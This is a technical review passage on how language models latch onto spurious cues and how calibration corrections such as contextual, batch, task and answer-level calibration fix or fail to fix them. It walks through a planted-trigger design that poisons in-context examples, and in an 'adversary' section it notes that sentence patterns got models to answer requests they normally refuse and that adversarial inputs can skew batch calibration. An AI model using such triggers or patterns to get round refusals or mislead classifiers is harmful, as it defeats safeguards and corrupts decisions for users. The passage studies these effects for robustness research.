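Trained classifiers show similar gaps. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, on MultiNLI, an entailment task with a separate label for contradictions. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions, so a negation word can act as a cue for that label. The data fell into six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without a negation word. BERT's average accuracy was 82.5%, but its accuracy on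 the worst group was 65.7%.

The gap was larger for a model that sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour, which had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men were the smallest group, at 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. In a test set with the same proportions, misclassifying every blond man would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

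Worst-group accuracy can still miss problems inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a training method that had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on an original dataset, but its performance fell by about 35% when the make-up of the smallest groups changed. The measure also requires labelled texts and a list of suspected cues. If nobody checks for Spielberg's name, the unfavourable reviews that mention it are counted with the other unfavourable reviews, and high accuracy on those can hide the errors.

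## Tests with misleading words and irrelevant text

Researchers who plant a cue know which texts contain it, so they can measure how much it lowers accuracy. In 2023, such tests showed that one meaningless sentence could lower a model's accuracy by more than 50 points. Later work applied a reweighting correction to texts with known cues and still found large differences between groups. The main contrary evidence comes from *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which found that irrelevant text shifted the log-odds of image-reading models in a regular way. A correction fitted on one set of questions removed much of this shift on others.

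### Planted trigger words

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted triggers in the prompts of GPT-2 and OPT models. These models are now very old, so the accuracy figures are mostly history, but the design is still useful:

1. Choose a trigger that says nothing about the true label, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and choose a target label, such as Positive.
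2. Add the trigger to the end of every in-context example that has the target label. The examples now fit two rules, one based on meaning and one based on the trigger.
3. Add the trigger to test texts that have the other label. A model that goes by meaning still gets them right, and a model that goes by the trigger gets them wrong.

These are the results on SST-2 film reviews, with four examples in the prompt:

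| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Change with the word | Change with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.3% | −51.1 points | −48.1 points |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | −5.8 points | −21.8 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | −0.8 points | −27.4 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | −8.5 points | −23.6 points |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | −20.6 points | −33.7 points |

With the word trigger, GPT-2 Large was right on only 12% of the texts, far below the 50% one would expect from guessing.

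The trigger has this effect only when it appears in both the in-context examples and the test texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed by less than five points in all but one case when the trigger was only in the examples, and accuracy changed by less than four points when it was only in the test texts. So the trigger has little effect on its own, and it becomes a cue because of the examples.

Tang and colleagues didn't test any correction, so the effects of reweighting described here are inferred from the mathematics. Contextual calibration would probably correct little, because "N/A" doesn't contain the trigger and the label offset probably hardly changed, given that accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. A larger constant could cancel the trigger's effect. But as in the four-group example, if the trigger adds more to the log-odds than the gap between positive and negative evidence,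 no single threshold works for a mixture of texts with and without it. The published results are accuracies rather than log-odds, so we can't tell how often the triggers exceeded that gap.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites several other studies with the same trend. But the planted-trigger results only partly support this conclusion. On average over four datasets, the word trigger lowered the four OPT models' scores by 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, from smallest to largest model, so most of the trend comes from the 13-billion-parameter model. The sentence trigger lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, between 29.5 and 32.9 points. On product reviews, the largest OPT model's score fell the least with the sentence trigger.

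On SST-2, a trigger at the end of the text did the most damage and a trigger at a random place did the least, perhaps because a fixed position makes the pattern easier to pick up. Surprisingly, a trigger in just one of eight examples did more damage than a trigger in four of them, so users can't assume that a coincidence in a single example is harmless.

The damage shrank as the number of examples grew. Many people choose prompts by picking the examples that give the best accuracy on ordinary validation texts, but this didn't reduce the damage. Writing the target label's examples in Shakespearean English also worked as a cue, so the cue doesn't have to be an odd word.

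A cue can be broader still. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 prompts in which the examples about one concept, such as food, all had the same sentiment. This skewed its answers more than balanced prompts did. A filter for one suspicious word would miss this kind of cue, because "salsa" in the examples can affect a review that mentions only "Thai steak". For two labels, their measure of the bias is

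bias = (change in accuracy on positive texts) − (change in accuracy on negative texts)

where each change is the accuracy on texts with the concept minus the accuracy on texts without it. The measure is zero if the concept makes no difference, but it also depends on where the threshold is. In the noisy version of the four-group example, subtracting the average log-odds raises it from 73 to 114 points, even though worst-group accuracy improves from 3% to 42%.

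Training a model specifically to learn from examples doesn't automatically protect it from misleading cues. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained models in the usual way to classify bird photographs from labelled examples, and the models still did worse when the background was misleading.

### Later models

Two tests from 2025 used cues that models had already learned in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), the cue was plausibility. The test used three versions of a set of logic problems called PrOntoQA, and the content agreed with common sense in one version, contradicted it in another and was nonsense in the third:

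| Model | Common sense | Nonsense | Against common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.5% | 78.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 86.5% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The nonsense version separates the effect of unfamiliar content from that of misleading content. GPT-4o lost about 7 points when the content was unfamiliar, and another 11 when it pointed to the wrong answer. Writing out its reasoning removed nearly all of the second loss. On a harder set of problems about cause and effect, GPT-4o scored about 56% in every version, which is too close to chance to reveal much about the cue's effect. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 70% to 72%, and did no worse on problems that contradicted common sense than on those that agreed with it.

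*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sentence patterns. If many questions about countries have the same sequence of parts of speech, a model may learn to treat that sequence as a sign that the answer is a country. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

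A later test of finished models on tweet sentiment paired each tweet with a prompt pattern from its own task or from a different one. OLMo-2 7B, an open model, fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the pattern came from another task and synonyms replaced some of the prompt's words. GPT-4o's results were similar. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on the tweets with either pattern, and on an entailment task it fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The size of the drop therefore varies a lot between models.

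These scores come from uncorrected models, so they don't show what reweighting would do. The models are also outdated, but the 2026 tests described earlier show that a word or two can still change answers. Those tests changed only the group named in a hateful sentence or the gender in a patient's notes. None of these tests repeats the planted-trigger design on the strongest models of late 2026, and the size of the effect on those models is unknown.

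### When the examples fit two features

In the planted-trigger tests, the researchers decided which rule was correct. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measures which rule a model picks when the examples fit two rules equally well. In one prompt, every example labelled "1" was a positive film review and every example labelled "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The test texts were positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which the two rules give opposite labels.

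Si and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 (davinci) with the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 examples, and each test set had 1,200 texts, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. Across competing features such as length, punctuation and capital letters, davinci followed sentiment 89.3% of the time and text-davinci-002 97.3%. Neither model had a clear preference on a dataset of toxic comments. On MultiNLI, however, davinci labelled 88.5% of the texts by genre (such as government documents or fiction) rather than by the relation between the two sentences.

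They applied contextual calibration throughout, so these preferences remained after reweighting. There is no uncalibrated version to compare with, but the balanced design shows that the preferences can't be label bias. A model that always answers "1" agrees with each feature exactly half the time, so an offset towards one label pulls both figures towards 50% and can't produce 88.5%.

If the intended rule is the relation between the sentences, davinci classified only 11.5% of the MultiNLI texts correctly. Moving the threshold could probably raise that to little more than 50%, because a model that classifies by genre ranks most of these texts in the wrong order.

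Changing the prompt worked better, but not for every feature. This table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed a feature other than sentiment when Si and colleagues tried to make it do so:

| Change to the prompt | Film or restaurant review | Full stop or exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Label words that name the feature | 99.5% | 3.4% |
| An instruction | 98.9% | about 15% |
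| Half the examples replaced by ones that fit only the intended feature | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| An explanation after each example | 73.6% | 49.5% |

Every change made the model sort reviews by subject most of the time, but none made it reliably sort them by punctuation. Instructions had little average effect on davinci, which had no instruction tuning. Even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, the model still followed it on 98% of the reviews.

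### Reweighting tested on known cues

A misleading pattern in the examples can also produce an ordinary label offset. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J four sets of labelled news stories with the same labels in the same order. In each set, all the stories leaned towards one subject, whatever their labels. In the business set, for example, a story labelled "world" might be about an investment conference. On a balanced test set, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 34% with the business-heavy examples and 25% with the examples about world affairs. Each of the other three sets also raised the average probability of the label that matched its subject.

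The slanted examples stay in the prompt for every test story, so one constant per label can correct the average shift they cause. Jang and colleagues estimate it much as leave-one-out calibration does, but they also run each example's text with its words shuffled, to measure the pull of individual words:

prior(label) = average over the examples of [ ½ P(label | text) + ½ P(label | shuffled text) ]

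Over 27 datasets, the full method raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. With "N/A" in place of the shuffled text, the score was only 0.49, and with random words from the test set it was 0.57. When arbitrary numbers replaced the label words, the full method raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49, while the "N/A" version lowered it to 0.38. As in the earlier tests, real text gave a better estimate of the offset than a dummy input did. But these scores are averages over whole datasets, so it's unclear from them whether the correction helped on the particular texts where a cue had misled the model.

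*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) does report results by group. It applied Holtzman and colleagues' correction to classifiers built on two models, BERT and Ada, and measured average and worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | BERT: average / worst group | Ada: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 51.0% / 37.3% | 73.3% / 31.2% |
| HateXplain | 60.9% / 15.8% | 61.9% / 31.6% |
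| Amazon | 78.0% / 57.7% | 71.2% / 50.5% |
| Gender Bias | 85.4% / 83.2% | 84.2% / 77.8% |

After the correction, the worst group scored at least 13 points below the average on three of the four datasets. The comparison lists no uncorrected scores, so it doesn't show whether the correction narrowed or widened these gaps.

The paper's own method, RoboShot, edits the model's internal representation of each text. It had better worst-group accuracy than the correction in five of the eight cases. Using both did best in four, which would be consistent with the two methods repairing different errors. On CivilComments, adding the correction to RoboShot raised Ada's average accuracy from 56.6% to 68.3% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 35.0%.

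*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline that estimates a separate prior for each value of the cue, in two versions. The batch version averages the label probabilities over the texts with each value of the cue, then corrects each text with the average for its own value. The contextual version uses content-free inputs that contain the cue. For a mathematics task, the content-free input keeps the problem, replaces the solution with "[solution omitted]" and adds a sentence with someone's opinion.

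In principle, this removes the limit of one weight per label. In the four-group example, the average log-odds are 0.5 without the cue and 2.9 with it, and subtracting the matching average from each text's log-odds classifies every text correctly. The batch version still assumes that both labels are equally common, now separately among texts with the cue and texts without it. The contextual version avoids that assumption but again relies on a dummy input.

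Both versions also require the user to know the cue and detect it in each text. Song and colleagues point out that most studies of in-context learning assume the user can do this, and that the assumption may fail on new tasks. Their survey lists contextual calibration, PMI and batch calibration among the remedies for "shortcuts", but it uses that word both for a general preference for a label and for the effect of a planted word. Evidence that these methods correct a general preference doesn't show that they also correct the effect of a planted word.

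### Irrelevant text in every input

Wang and colleagues asked four models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. In the main version, the sentence came after the question and was introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". Adding it usually moved the models' answers towards "no". The largest drop was on the MME benchmark, where Qwen2-VL 7B's score fell from 87.6% to 60.1%.

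For each question, they compared the log-odds of "yes" over "no" with and without the added text. The points lay close to a straight line:

log-odds with text ≈ a × log-odds without text + b

For LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, the slope a was 0.55, the intercept b was −1.05, and the line explained 90% of the variance. A "yes" therefore stays "yes" only if its original log-odds were above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which is a probability of 87%. As expected, most of the answers that changed originally had low confidence.

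Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The added text takes some of the model's attention away from the image and the question. If the original input keeps a share λ, then

log-odds with text ≈ λ × log-odds without text + (1 − λ) × log-odds suggested by the added text

Here a is λ, and b is the last term. With λ at 0.55, the added text alone would have to produce log-odds of about −2.3, a fairly strong "no". The derivation assumes that the attention scores of the original input stay about the same and that small changes inside the model have proportional effects. The paper presents it as a reason to expect a straight line, not as a full causal account.

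To undo the shift, they estimated a and b on some of the questions and applied the reverse formula to the rest:

corrected log-odds = (log-odds with text − b) / a

They also took the values from POPE and used them on the other benchmarks. These are LLaVA's accuracies:

| Benchmark | Without text | With text | Corrected | Corrected with POPE's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.1% | 78.0% | 84.6% | – |
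| AMBER | 82.7% | 74.9% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| MME | 78.7% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| GQA | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

The correction recovered about 60% to 80% of the lost accuracy, and the values from POPE worked almost as well as each benchmark's own. Estimating these values requires no true labels, only runs with and without the added text. The line doesn't account for some answers that stayed wrong. On GQA, the added text changed 36.3% of the answers, and 14.8% still differed from the originals after the correction.

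Only one of the formula's two parameters, b, affects the answers. The other is a positive divisor, which doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so the corrected answer is "yes" whenever the log-odds with text are above b, which is −1.05. Contextual calibration also applies a single threshold, but Wang and colleagues measured the shift on real questions instead of on a dummy input.

The size of the problem depends on how one reads the model's answer. The table takes answers from the sign of the log-odds. In LLaVA's written answers, the added text lowered accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.2% on POPE and from 78.5% to 77.6% on MME, so the correction mostly repaired a loss that a user reading those answers would hardly have noticed. The added text lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B's written answers much more, but corrections are reported only for LLaVA.

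### Why a hidden cue is different

This bias is correctable because every input has the same kind of text in the same place. Further tests with LLaVA on POPE show how much depends on that:

| Added to the input | a | b | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly related" line and Wikipedia sentence, after the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| "Possibly related" line alone, after the question | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |
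| "Possibly related" line and Wikipedia sentence, before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |
| Caption from a photo collection, after the question | 0.48 | −1.20 | 20.7% |
| Caption from a photo collection, before the question | 0.62 | +0.19 | 6.0% |

Most of the shift comes from the line that introduces the irrelevant text. This line is identical in every input, so it is in effect part of the prompt, and its influence is a label offset. With a more neutral introduction, the Wikipedia sentence itself contributed more. But each input still had one random sentence, and random sentences seem to push the model in roughly the same direction.

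A correction fitted to one arrangement can make answers worse in another. With the Wikipedia sentence before the question, b is almost zero, so a threshold of −1.05 would turn many correct "no" answers into "yes". The sign of b can also change. On a more realistic set of image questions, LLaVA's b was +0.32 with irrelevant text and −1.87 with text that matched the image. The straight line also fitted this set less well for some models, explaining only 58% of the variance for Qwen2-VL 7B with irrelevant text.

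Now suppose only some inputs contain the added text, and two questions both get log-odds of −0.5, one with the text and one without it. For the question with the text, the original log-odds were about (−0.5 + 1.05)/0.55 = 1.0, so the answer should go back to "yes". For the other, −0.5 is already the original score, so the answer should stay "no". A single threshold gives both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

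A user who can see which inputs contain the extra text can delete it or correct only those inputs. Neither is possible if the user can't identify the cue, because estimating a and b requires the same input with and without it, and making such pairs requires knowing what to remove. A name like "Spielberg" is harder to remove than an unrelated sentence because it is part of the review.

A constant correction also works only if the bias shifts scores in the same direction each time. Wang and colleagues tested text that said an object was absent when it was in the image and present when it wasn't. This text lowers the score for "yes" when "yes" is correct and raises it when "no" is correct, so a constant that helps one group of questions hurts the other.

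### Inputs an adversary can write

An adversary can choose both the cue and the inputs that contain it. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) used a search to find seemingly irrelevant text that steers a model's answers. Some of this text skewed multiple-choice answers towards certain positions more than the direct command to "always pick the first answer" did. Shaib and colleagues found that sentence patterns alone could get OLMo-2 and GPT-4o to answer some requests they would normally refuse.

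A fixed correction offers little protection against an adversary, who only has to shift the log-odds past the threshold, wherever it is. A stricter threshold requires a larger shift but misclassifies more texts that haven't been manipulated.

Batch calibration adds another weakness because the adversary's texts help set the threshold for all the others. If 90 honest reviews have an average Positive probability of 50% and the adversary adds ten that score 100%, the batch average rises to 55%. Honest reviews that score between 50% and 55% then change from Positive to Negative, even though their text is the same. A user who expects such inputs can protect the threshold by estimating the prior on texts from a trusted source, but cues in the adversary's own texts can still mislead the classifier.

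## Entailment tasks and corrections computed for each input

Correcting a bias that appears only in some inputs requires an estimate of the bias that changes with the input. Entailment tasks, also called natural language inference, offer a way to get one. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Usually, neither is enough on its own to determine the answer. If the model strongly favours one answer after seeing only the hypothesis, that preference is probably a bias, and a user can measure it for each hypothesis.

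### Answering without the premise

Classifiers trained on entailment data often do well without the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses in SNLI, a human-written dataset with three labels. Without seeing a premise, it labeled 88% of examples correctly on entailment data from GPT-4. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method based on word counts, reached 82%.

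Single words explain much of this. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) finds "give-away words" by computing, for each word and label,

P(label | word) = hypotheses with the word and the label / hypotheses with the word

If "nobody" appears in 100 hypotheses and 90 of them are contradictions, a classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody".

A language model that is only prompted hasn't trained on the dataset's labels in this way, so if it answers from the hypothesis alone, it needs another source of information, such as its memory of the hypothesis.

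### Attestation bias

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that models are more likely to label a hypothesis as entailed if it is attested, meaning that the training data support it. They call this attestation bias. They tested for attestation by asking each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without searching the training data, so strictly speaking the test measures whether the model labels the hypothesis true.

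To separate memory from inference, the researchers replaced the premises with random ones. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't, although the hypothesis is just as familiar. With the random premises, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailed" when they classified the hypothesis as true. A manual check found that about 10% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so some of the "entailed" answers were correct.

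McKenna and colleagues also split the original pairs by whether memory pointed to the right answer. It does when an attested hypothesis is entailed or an unattested one isn't. These are the scores on Levy/Holt, a set of short factual statements, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Memory points to the right answer | Memory points to the wrong answer | Wrong answer, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
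| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 |

The score is a rescaled area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks the pairs, so applying one weight per label can't improve it. When what they had memorized suggested the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 ranked the pairs little better than chance.

Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" helped because the models use names to recall facts. But it also lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on pairs where the recalled facts had supported the right answer. Instructing the models to ignore recalled facts made little difference.

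Later models have the same bias. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models answered "entailed" for attested hypotheses than for unattested ones when the premise was random. The gap was 23 points for Llama-3-8B, 33 for Mistral-7B and 26 for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Prompting these models to reason step by step reduced the gap by 9 to 11 points. For Llama-3-70B, it fell only from 19 points to 16.

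### Task calibration

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Task Calibration*, propose asking the model for its answer three times: with the premise only, with the hypothesis only, and with both. Their method then favours labels that the two halves support together more than they do separately:

score(y) = P(y | both) × log [ P(y | both)² / ( P(y | premise) × P(y | hypothesis) ) ]

The formula comes from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the PMI between input and label, log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ], averaged over all inputs and labels. Li and colleagues start with what the pair tells us about the label and subtract the average of what the halves tell us:

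I(premise, hypothesis; Y) − ½ I(premise; Y) − ½ I(hypothesis; Y)

The label prior P(y) cancels, because the formula subtracts its log once in the first term and adds half of it back in each of the others. So nobody has to estimate it. What remains is the average of

log P(y | both) − ½ log P(y | premise) − ½ log P(y | hypothesis)

This average weights each combination by P(premise, hypothesis) × P(y | both). The first factor is the same for every label of a given input, so it doesn't affect which label is chosen. The second is the multiplier at the front of the score. Doubling the result removes the factors of 1/2 and gives the square inside the logarithm.

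The last step is a heuristic. Mutual information is an average over many inputs, and its definition does not imply that the label with the largest term is correct for a particular input.

Here are three pairs adapted from McKenna and colleagues' examples, with invented probabilities of "true", meaning that the premise entails the hypothesis:

| Premise and hypothesis | Right answer | Both | Premise only | Hypothesis only | Score for "true" | Score for "false" |
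|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush was Governor of Texas → Bush is a politician from Texas | true | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| Bush resided in Texas → Bush is a politician from Texas | false | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies → Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies | true | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.27 |

For the second pair, "true" scores 0.70 × ln(0.49/0.495), or about −0.01, and "false" scores 0.30 × ln(0.09/0.045), or about 0.21, so the corrected answer is "false".

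Without a correction, the model answers "true" to all three and gets the second one wrong. No single threshold gets all three right, because the second pair has a higher probability of "true" than the third. Task calibration gets all three right because it sets a separate threshold for each pair. The threshold for "true" is about 75% for the two pairs about Bush, whose hypothesis the model rates as likely even without the premise, and about 42% for the pair about cookies. If the premise alone and the hypothesis alone give the same probability of "true", that probability is the threshold.

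### How much of the bias it removes

With two labels, and leaving out the multiplier at the front, the correction in log-odds is

corrected log-odds = log-odds(both) − ½ log-odds(premise) − ½ log-odds(hypothesis)

A label offset that is the same in all three queries cancels, but the method subtracts only half of a bias that comes from the hypothesis alone. If a familiar hypothesis adds 2.4 to the log-odds of "true", 1.2 remains. Li and colleagues gave the premise and hypothesis equal weight because the model they examined was biased on both. Subtracting the score for each in full would remove all 2.4, but it would subtract the shared offset twice.

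Removing half of the cue's effect can still be useful. Suppose the four groups in the earlier example are entailment pairs, the cue is in the hypothesis, and the evidence of +1 or −1 appears only when the model sees both the premise and the hypothesis. After the correction, the positive pairs score 1 without the cue and 2.2 with it, while the negative pairs score −1 and 0.2. Every positive pair now ranks above every negative pair, but the negative pairs with the cue still score above zero. A constant correction afterwards could fix them.

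### Results on 13 datasets

Li and colleagues tested two small instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, without in-context examples. Six datasets were entailment tasks, five asked whether a text was for or against something, and two asked whether sentences or questions were duplicates. The averages below are calculated from their individual results, which are accuracies for most datasets:

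| Method | Mistral, average of 13 | Phi-3, average of 13 | Phi-3, CB | Phi-3, QNLI | Phi-3, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.4 | 57.3 | 39.3 | 72.7 | 58.9 |
| Contextual calibration | 61.8 | 52.6 | 10.7 | 71.4 | 36.6 |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 59.7 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Domain-context calibration | 61.8 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Batch calibration | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 74.8 | 63.7 |
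| Task calibration | 66.3 | 67.1 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 59.9 |

Task calibration beat the uncorrected model on every dataset. It beat all the other methods on 12 of the 13 datasets with Mistral and on 10 with Phi-3. CB inflates the averages, since it has only 56 test items. Without CB, task calibration leads batch calibration by about 3 points with Mistral and 2 with Phi-3.

The clearest case where task calibration helped little is Phi-3 on MNLI, where it added one point and domain-context calibration added almost eight. Batch calibration also did better than task calibration for Phi-3 on SciTail, a set of science statements, and for Mistral on VAST, which asks about a text's stance on a topic. PMI's lead for Phi-3 on WNLI is only one question out of 71.

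Li and colleagues also applied batch calibration to all three queries before combining them. This raised Phi-3's score on MNLI from 59.9 to 69.2, which would fit with task calibration alone leaving part of the bias. But it lowered Mistral's score on CB from 82.1 to 69.6.

They also turned ordinary classification into entailment by using the text as the premise and a fixed claim, such as "the text expresses hate speech", as the hypothesis. On the HateSpeech18 dataset, task calibration raised Phi-3's score from 33.8 to 61.0. Most of that gain made up for the entailment format, which worked poorly for the model. Phi-3 scored 59.4 without any correction when the prompt asked for the class directly.

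It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing bias tied to particular inputs. Li and colleagues point out that over 90% of Mistral's errors on SciTail matched the answer it gave from the hypothesis alone. But an ordinary offset towards "true" would produce the same match, because it would push both answers the same way. The method's lead over batch calibration is better evidence, although batch calibration also loses accuracy when the classes are unbalanced, as they are in several of these datasets. A comparison with the best possible single threshold, or separate scores for attested and unattested hypotheses, would show more directly whether the method corrects the bias McKenna and colleagues found.

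### When one half contains real evidence

Task calibration discounts whatever the premise or the hypothesis predicts alone, even when that prediction is right. For example, the hypothesis "The empty box is full of books" contradicts itself, so the answer is "false" for any ordinary premise, such as "Maria packed her books on Friday". Suppose the model gives "false" a probability of 0.98 from the hypothesis alone, 0.60 from the premise alone and 0.80 from both together. The task calibration score is then 0.07 for "false" and 0.32 for "true", so the correction changes a right answer to a wrong one.

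Li and colleagues found a related failure on QNLI, the task on which dummy inputs had misled PaLM 2. In one example, the question is where in Fresno the neighbourhood of Sunnyside is, but the only information in the sentence is that parts of it are within the city. Phi-3 wrongly answered "true", meaning that the sentence contains the answer. Given either the question or the sentence alone, it correctly answered "false", so the correction pushed its answer for the pair further towards "true". Li and colleagues call such failures rare, at about 5% of the model's original errors.

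The paper reports that the correction fixed 61% of the original errors on QNLI, but that figure doesn't count the right answers that the correction made wrong. Phi-3 was wrong on 27.3% of the questions, so fixing 61% of its errors would by itself have raised its accuracy by almost 17 points. Accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If the 61% refers to Phi-3, as the paper's examples do, about 11% of all the questions must have gone from right to wrong, or roughly one in seven of the answers that had been right.

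Another of their experiments suggests that the halves seldom contained much real evidence that these models could use. They applied batch calibration to the predictions from each half and combined the results without showing the model the full pair. On QNLI, both models scored between 49% and 50%, which is chance, and on MNLI they scored about 36%, close to chance for three labels. Discounting the halves probably removed little evidence on average in these two datasets, even if it made some individual answers wrong. On IAM, a stance dataset, Phi-3 reached 64.9% this way, so the halves may have been more informative there.

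A more basic problem is that task calibration's formula works best if a fair model has no preference between labels when half the input is missing. Li and colleagues say that a fair model should instead answer "not entailed", and they count other answers as evidence of bias. Suppose a model follows their ideal and gives "false" a probability of 99% for each half alone. The threshold for "false" on the full pair is then also 99%, so a pair that the model correctly rates 90% "false" is labeled "true". Contextual calibration has the same difficulty with "Neither" on CB. Task calibration was less affected here because the model Li and colleagues examined often answered "true" with half the input missing. The method could work less well on a better model that follows their ideal more closely.

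Partial queries can also miss biases that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. McKenna and colleagues found that models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. A model that sees only one of the two can't compare them, so querying each separately may not reveal this bias.

### Answer-level calibration

Multiple-choice questions don't come with a premise and a hypothesis, but a user can still compare the full question with a neutral prompt. Domain-conditional PMI subtracts an answer's entire log probability under the neutral prompt. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argues that this is too much when the question gives the model plenty to go on, and scales the subtraction for each question:

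score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − g × log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The scale g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the model's predictions for the next token are after the two prompts. Kumar tried two measures, where p and q are the probabilities of each token in the vocabulary after the question and after the neutral prompt:

- One minus the total variation distance: g = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|
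- The Bhattacharyya coefficient: g = Σ √(p × q)

If the question doesn't change the model's predictions, g is 1 and every option scores zero, because the question has added no information. If the predictions with and without the question have no tokens in common, g is 0 and the raw probability determines the answer.

In the earlier pumice question, full subtraction picks "igneous rock" over "water". The scaled version does so only if g is above 0.43. Below that, it subtracts too little of the prior to offset how common "water" is.

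These are accuracies for GPT-2 XL without in-context examples:

| Score | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | ARC Easy | WinoGrande | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 37.2% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 49.3% |
| Per-token average | 33.8% | 71.3% | 50.7% | 55.0% | 65.4% |
| Full subtraction (g = 1) | 47.9% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| Scaled, total variation | 46.2% | 71.6% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 53.8% |
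| Scaled, Bhattacharyya | 49.7% | 70.8% | 56.5% | 54.1% | 59.2% |

Scaling mainly prevents the losses that full subtraction causes. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, full subtraction lowered the score by almost 11 points, and both scaled versions avoided this loss. Nothing helped on WinoGrande, where every score was close to chance. On SWAG, the per-token average was clearly better.

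The scaled score also changed which questions GPT-2 XL got right. On PIQA, the right answer was the more probable option under the neutral prompt for 65% of questions. Raw scoring got 94% of those questions right but only 27% of the others. The Bhattacharyya version got 81% and 52% right, with almost the same overall accuracy. With full subtraction, accuracy on the worse of the two groups was slightly higher, at 54%, but overall accuracy was much lower.

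Answer-level calibration recomputes the strength of the correction for each question but doesn't measure the question's own bias. Its neutral prompt leaves the question out, so, as with PMI, it can't show the effect of a misleading word such as "bank" in a question about rivers. A misleading word that strongly changes the model's predictions also lowers g, which weakens the correction. Task calibration can address this kind of bias because its partial queries contain the words that cause it.

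### Choosing the parts and paying for them

Task calibration triples the number of queries, though a user who checks many hypotheses against one premise needs to run the premise-only query only once. Li and colleagues say that pruning and quantization, which make models smaller, could reduce the computation required. They also acknowledge that the method, like most earlier corrections, requires access to the model's probabilities. Answer-level calibration adds one neutral query per option.

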